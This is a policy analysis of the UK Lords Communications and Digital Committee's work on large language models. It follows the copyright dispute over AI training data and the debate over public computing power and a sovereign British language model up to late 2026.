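The copyright dispute began before the inquiry. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office proposed letting anyone carry out text and data mining for commercial purposes without a licence. The committee criticised the proposal in an earlier report on the creative industries, a sector worth £108 billion, and the government dropped it. Ministers then asked AI developers and copyright owners to negotiate a voluntary code.

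Dan Conway, who ran the Publishers Association, accused LLM developers of infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale". He said their models' output clearly showed that the developers had used Books3, a collection of pirated books. The *Financial Times* said developers had chosen not to use legal ways to obtain its journalism. The Society of Authors said AI systems "would simply collapse" without creators' work.

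OpenAI acknowledged that developers could not train today's leading models without copyrighted works, but maintained that "copyright law does not forbid training". Microsoft compared training to reading, and argued that developers should not need a licence to analyse publicly available works that they had accessed legally. Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI warned that restricting data could produce worse or more biased models. These were good reasons to give developers access to the works, but not to make that access free.

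The legal argument turns on what happens to a work during training:

1. A crawler collects text from a website and transfers it to a processing platform, which may involve making a temporary copy.
2. Software divides the text into short sequences called tokens.
3. Training on the tokens produces a model that contains statistical representations of the text and does not necessarily hold the original works.

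Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, storing a work electronically counts as copying it, with exceptions for transient or incidental copies. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University London, said these exceptions were narrow and did not cover LLMs. She also rejected the comparison between training an LLM and a person reading, because people who read for interest have no commercial purpose. She argued that legality should depend on a developer's purpose in using a work rather than on the technical method. This is a persuasive account of what copyright is for, but courts must still decide whether a developer made an unlawful copy, and where.

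The committee sided with the rightsholders on principle. It said in paragraph 245 that it was unfair for technology firms to make vast profits from other people's work without permission or payment. It called the application of the law "complex" and asked the government to say whether existing protections were sufficient. Camrose preferred to wait for the courts. Rob Sherman of Meta thought the courts could take "a decade or more", and the committee feared that the disputed practices would have become normal by then.

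### Opting out and checking the data

Stability AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the German developer Aleph Alpha supported an opt-out system, in which developers may use a work unless its owner objects. Getty Images said that copyright requires permission in advance. Publishers' Licensing Services added that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn a work, so an objection may come too late. But Richard Mollet of RELX thought the EU's mixture of opting in and opting out worked "tolerably well".

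The committee did not choose between opt-in and opt-out systems, but said creators must be able to exercise their rights under either and developers should disclose what their crawlers were for. It also recommended a mechanism for rightsholders to check training data (paragraph 259). Google DeepMind considered such schemes technically "challenging", while PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, said developers should have built record-keeping into their products from the start. The ability to check matters more than the choice between the two systems, because rightsholders who cannot find out whether a developer used their work cannot enforce an objection or demand payment.

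The committee's support for licensing is in some tension with its support for competition. A large developer can afford to license millions of works much more easily than a start-up or an open-source project can. Stowell acknowledged part of this problem in the 2024 debate, when she mentioned critics who saw licensing deals as an insurance policy that further strengthened big technology firms. In her May letter, she raised a similar concern that a few large publishers might obtain deals while smaller outlets lost out. Collective licences and the large public datasets that the committee recommended at paragraph 256 could help, but only if small developers could afford them and small creators received a share.

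### "Inadequate and deteriorating"

The committee had given the voluntary talks until spring 2024 to succeed. The government confirmed in its White Paper response that the talks had failed (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*). In her formal response, Donelan promised more work with both sides and accepted that developers should be more transparent about training data. She declined to comment on the legal dispute while cases were before the courts.

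In her letter, Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". She contrasted about £400 million for the AI Safety Institute with a failed series of roundtables on copyright, and said inaction amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". She also dismissed Donelan's legal excuse as "misguided and unconvincing". Stowell was right about this, because ministers can say whether they intend to change the law without commenting on how a judge should apply the present one. Two weeks later, Donelan conceded that the framework might need "legal clarification" but offered no timetable.

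### The opt-out plan and its withdrawal

The Labour government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 with four options:

- leave the law as it was
- strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases
- allow data mining under a broad exception
- allow data mining unless rightsholders opted out, with measures on transparency

It preferred the last. A month earlier, Stowell had warned in the Lords that an opt-out system would fail unless owners could check whether developers had respected their wishes, and developers faced meaningful sanctions for failing to do so.

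The consultation drew 11,520 responses, most of which rejected the government's preferred plan. Many came from the creative industries and used or adapted template letters, so the total is better evidence of organised opposition than of public opinion. More seriously, the plan satisfied neither side. Creators thought opting out was impractical, while some in AI and research said the plan would still be more restrictive than the rules in other countries.

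The dispute also spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, then going through Parliament. The resulting Act, passed on 19 June 2025, required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the deadline as nine months.

Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026, just as the deadline expired. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dropped the opt-out plan as the preferred option but did not name a new one. Ministers said they would not reform copyright until they were confident of the benefits, and described the evidence as limited and uncertain. They did propose ending copyright protection for computer-generated works that have no human author.

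The government's main difficulty was that developers can train models wherever the law is most permissive and then offer them in Britain. A British copyright exception might therefore attract little new investment, and stricter British rules might do little for authors whose work developers use abroad. This does not justify delay on transparency, because Parliament could require companies that sell models in Britain to disclose the training data, wherever they trained them.

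The committee had by then returned to the subject under a new chair, Baroness Keeley. On 6 March 2026 it urged ministers to focus on "strengthening licensing, transparency and enforcement within the existing framework", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Drop plans for AI-related copyright exception, UK ministers urged* (2026). This was firmer than its position in 2024, when it was willing to consider an opt-out system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) notes that the committee also wanted developers to disclose more about training data than the summaries the EU requires.

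The government responded on 15 May that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. Keeley was pleased that ministers no longer favoured the opt-out plan, which she called "unworkable" in a statement carried by WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

Progress on transparency has been slow. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights* petitioned Parliament for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice as part of a wider review. On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask who now led on the issue (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would publish its review and when it would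 open the consultation it had scheduled for the summer on digital replicas of people's faces and voices.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

The courts have not settled the matter either. Getty sued Stability AI over its image model, Stable Diffusion, but dropped many of the most interesting claims at trial, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. Getty abandoned its claim that training the model infringed copyright because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, holding that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's images.

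This supports the developers' argument that a finished model is different from the works used to train it, but it does not decide whether a developer may copy those works in Britain during training. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains the limits of that appeal. Even if Getty wins, British developers will still need another case, or an Act of Parliament, to know whether they can train on copyrighted work without permission.

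## Public computing power and a sovereign language model

The committee also wanted to make Britain less dependent on a few foreign AI companies, and it made two proposals. It called for more computing power, with incentives for private investment and fair access for researchers and small firms. It also asked the government to study whether the state should acquire a sovereign LLM capability, meaning a language model that the state controls and can run on its own secure systems. The proposals are related because training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but neither requires the other. A department can run a purchased model on a modest number of servers, and many users of a national supercomputer will never train a language model.

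### Public money and Microsoft's

In March 2023 the government announced £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a group of machines for AI research. An exascale computer can perform a billion billion calculations per second. Ministers added £500 million in November. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted at paragraph 85 that big technology firms were spending far more. Microsoft alone was investing £2.5 billion in UK data centres over three years.

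The gap was wider for AI than these totals suggest, since the £800 million that Donelan listed for AI research was about a third of Microsoft's figure. Most of the rest of the government's total was for the general-purpose exascale machine in Edinburgh. However, Microsoft was building data centres for paying customers, so the comparison is a better guide to the scale of the industry than to what British researchers needed.

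Three witnesses thought that public money could still matter. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, said the government's investments provided the right "ingredients" for UK-led innovation. A 2023 review he led had found that public investment in AI compute was "seriously lagging", as Baroness Wheatcroft reminded the Lords in November 2024 (Hansard). The government announced the money after he had finished the review, so the two judgements are compatible.

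Dame Muffy Calder, vice-principal of the University of Glasgow, wanted a "national resource" that gave academics fair access for research on LLMs. Jeremy Silver, who ran the technology accelerator Digital Catapult, said the government could not match big technology firms' spending but could get more from what it spent by opening public computing power to smaller businesses.

Calder and Silver gave the better reason for public spending, which was that universities could not afford the computing power for much LLM research. A public machine can support useful work that no company has a commercial reason to fund. But sharing it fairly among many small projects would leave less time for a large one, such as building a British rival to the leading models.

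The committee agreed that the government would struggle to afford as much computing power as its leading competitors. In paragraphs 92 and 93 it recommended incentives for private investment, designed to maximise energy efficiency, and fair access terms for researchers and small firms. Rachel Coldicutt had warned that new facilities could overburden local electricity grids, and suggested powering the facilities with surplus renewable energy.

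The committee also recommended help for university spin-outs and a review of funding for AI doctorates, since computers are of little use without people who have the skills to use them. Donelan acknowledged that inflation and higher stipends meant public money would support fewer doctoral students at the national AI training centres, but she hoped private funding would make up the difference.

### Three ways to acquire a model

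The committee thought LLMs could reduce paperwork across government and support health, education and intelligence work. In paragraphs 98 and 99, it compared three ways the state could acquire a model.

| Option | Control | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a commercial model off the shelf | Little oversight of safeguards, bias or data privacy | Cheap and quick | Dependence on the supplier |
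| Build a model from scratch | More control | Expensive | Government may be bad at this kind of research |
| Commission a developer and run the model on government systems | Government sets the standards and runs the model under licence | No separate estimate | Lower, but the developer could still fail to deliver what the government needs |

The committee rejected the first option as too risky and the second as unsuited to government. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, had criticised earlier digital projects that departments ran themselves. Under the third option, the developer would supply the software and expertise, and departments could fine-tune smaller versions for their own work. Calder said the UK already had "fabulous resources" in its health, statistical, geospatial and environmental data.

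This was a sensible preference, but the committee did not say what the third option would cost. Epoch had estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM cost $300 million to $600 million. Renting enough compute to train one might cost $40 million to $100 million, though the committee warned that this much might not be available. The committee also did not say whether the government would commission a new model, which might mean paying for training and much else, or pay a developer to adapt an existing one, which could cost far less.

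Future costs were a bigger obstacle. Epoch forecast that a leading model would cost between $600 million and $3 billion in three years' time. The upper figure was about £2.4 billion, more than all the public compute funding announced in 2023. Britain could therefore afford to train a model of 2023 quality, but would have found it very hard to keep replacing it with models as good as the best available.

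The committee also set limits on how departments should use a sovereign model. It thought it was too early to use LLMs in critical national infrastructure or the legal system. Phil Blunsom of Cohere wanted heavy regulation of any use that affected people's life outcomes. The Committee on Standards in Public Life pointed to Canada, which requires ethics assessments for automated decisions.

### Foreign developers and foreign chips

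A commissioned model would give the government some protection even if an American company had built it. Officials could keep patient records and confidential papers on government servers. The developer could not change the model overnight, and could not cut off access if the licence allowed continued use.

It would protect the government less well against faults introduced in the model's training. Officials could test how the model behaved, but even developers cannot always trace how an LLM reaches an answer. The government would also need a replacement once better models appeared, and might have to return to the same company. The terms of the licence would therefore matter at least as much as the developer's nationality. The government would need the model's parameters, the right to modify them and the freedom to hire another firm to maintain the system. The committee mentioned a licence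 but did not discuss these terms, although strategic dependence was one of its objections to buying an off-the-shelf model.

The UK also depends on other countries for chips. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, contains more than 5,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. A foreign government could not easily disable processors that the UK already had, but it could restrict sales of new ones.

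Baroness Harding of Winscombe raised this problem in November 2023, when she asked Viscount Camrose why nobody talked about the British chip company Graphcore. Camrose replied that building a semiconductor foundry would be extremely risky and cost "multiple tens of billions of pounds" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee). The Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024.

In November 2026 the government's Sovereign AI programme invested in Fractile, a firm in Bristol and London that is developing AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The investment may give Britain more influence over the supply chain, but British designers of advanced chips still need foreign foundries to make them.

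### The government's refusal

When Stowell asked about a sovereign LLM, Camrose said he could see the advantages "in principle" but wanted to wait for evidence. He thought the government's spending on compute would allow it to acquire a model later. One of his tests was whether public services had needs that commercial suppliers would not meet on favourable terms.

Donelan was more negative in April 2024. She judged that developing a sovereign model was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" while the market was so immature and changing so quickly. She also cited the cost of the infrastructure. Meanwhile, the government was working to improve open access models for its own use.

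Her case for waiting had some merit, since a model commissioned in early 2024 would soon have looked dated. But she did not really answer the committee, which had asked for a study of the options and had advised against building a model from scratch. The committee was partly to blame for the confusion, because its detailed recommendation referred to "acquiring" a sovereign capability while its executive summary referred to "developing" one.

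Some peers preferred a different kind of sovereign model. In the November 2024 debate, Lord Tarassenko proposed a set of medium-sized models trained on de-identified NHS records, including scans, test results and discharge summaries. NHS staff would use them free of charge, while companies and academics would pay. He thought the scheme could fund itself within five years. Tarassenko is a director of a healthcare AI company, but his argument was good, because NHS data is an advantage that American developers cannot easily reproduce. He was also realistic about the cost of competing with models such as GPT-4, and The Stack quoted him as calling the attempt "pointless" for that reason.

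Lord Vallance called the case for models built on trusted British data "a crucial one" (Hansard), but did not commit the government to building any.

### Edinburgh and Isambard-AI

In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved £800 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. It said the previous government had never budgeted for either project. Stowell told the Lords that the Edinburgh decision sent "the wrong message", and Wheatcroft asked whether new borrowing rules might allow ministers to reconsider.

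Vallance answered that exascale and AI computing were different and that AI machines mattered more for this purpose. That was a fair defence of the Edinburgh decision, but it did not justify withdrawing the £500 million, which was for AI. In June 2025 the government revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million.

Isambard-AI survived the cuts and opened fully in July 2025. Vallance had said that this machine and a smaller one in Cambridge would increase the UK's public AI capacity thirtyfold, but that capacity was very low to begin with. Meta reported using about 31 million processor-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model it released in 2024. Isambard-AI, which has chips of roughly the same generation, would need nearly eight months to do the same work, even if nobody else used it.

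The government returned to expanding public compute in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The technology investor Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, recommended increasing the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to power. These measures matched the committee's requests for more public compute and incentives for private investment, although the zones focused more on building quickly than on energy efficiency.

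In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a sovereign compute strategy alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

### Investing in companies instead

Clifford's plan also led to the Sovereign AI Unit, which now runs a £500 million venture fund, the UK Sovereign AI Fund. The fund offers young companies investments of £1 million to £10 million, fast-track visas and up to a million processor-hours on public supercomputers, according to its website, *Backing British AI Startups*. The free computing time is close to what Silver had suggested, but it goes to companies the state chooses to back, whereas the committee wanted fair access for small firms in general.

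The fund does much less to meet the committee's proposal for a sovereign model. The state can own shares in an AI company without controlling its model or having the right to run it on government systems. The fund's support is also too small to produce a leading general-purpose model. A million processor-hours is about a week of Isambard-AI's full capacity, or roughly a thirtieth of what Meta used. The fund therefore seeks new designs "that don't require hyperscaler budgets" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies).

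Woollacott's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (2026) reported an open letter in which some technology executives warned that Britain risked losing resilience and influence. They asked for 40 times the size of the fund, and stood to benefit if their own industry received the money. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government added a much smaller sum to the fund in October, £60 million, which was half the extra amount it gave the AI Security Institute.

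### Epoch's forecast

The cost of leading models has risen broadly as Epoch predicted, although the result depends on which costs are included. In 2025 Epoch estimated that xAI had spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, a little below the forecast range with more than a year of the forecast period left. But a final training run is only part of the cost. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than on the final training of released models.

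The lower end of the forecast looks about right if it covers only final training runs, but even $3 billion was too low if it includes the research needed to stay at the frontier. The wider measure is more relevant to Britain, because a government that wanted to keep a leading model up to date would have to pay for continuing research as well as a training run.

The Royal Statistical Society also told the committee that costs might fall, and the cost of matching a given level of performance has since dropped sharply. This strengthens the case for a modest sovereign model, because many official tasks do not need the most capable system.

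### The models that departments use

The government has relied heavily on the first option, buying commercial models. Its in-house AI team built Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In January 2026 ministers chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for jobseekers on GOV.UK, the government's website. The October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not risk relying entirely on "technology built overseas".

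These models are more capable than anything Britain could have built for the same money, and departments can use contracts to reduce some of the privacy risks. But the committee's concern about dependence has become more pressing as public services adopt the models. In September GOV.UK's founder warned that the country risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign companies (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*).

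Ministers are trying to give British suppliers more of this work. A competition for start-ups opened in August (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). On 2 December Narayan named the first two winners of a scheme supporting British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

Lumen Sovereign, a model planned by the London company Cosine, is the project closest to the committee's third option. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others have signed agreements to help shape the model, and that Cosine intends to train it on Isambard-AI. Government departments, the armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure could run it on networks not connected to the internet. Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI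 platform to keep government data off foreign systems* reports that the government's Sovereign AI programme is backing the project.

Lumen Sovereign would combine an outside developer with secure British systems, much as the committee recommended. But Cosine is designing a commercial product for many customers, and the committee wanted the state to commission a model to its own standards. The companies have signed memorandums of understanding, which are weaker evidence of demand than orders. The model would still depend on Nvidia's chips. Cosine calls it a frontier model, but it must compete with developers that spend billions of dollars on research.

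It is difficult to show that the committee's report caused any of these policies. Sir Tony Blair and Lord Hague of Richmond had argued for a domestic capability in February 2023, and the AI Council had proposed commissioning a model that April. Ghahramani's review had already called for more public compute. Tarassenko cited the committee when arguing for health models, and Vallance acknowledged that it had raised the subject. Stowell said in June 2025 that the committee's later inquiry into growing AI companies had drawn on its work on LLMs (Hansard's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025)). None of the three credited the report with a specific government decision on compute or a sovereign model.
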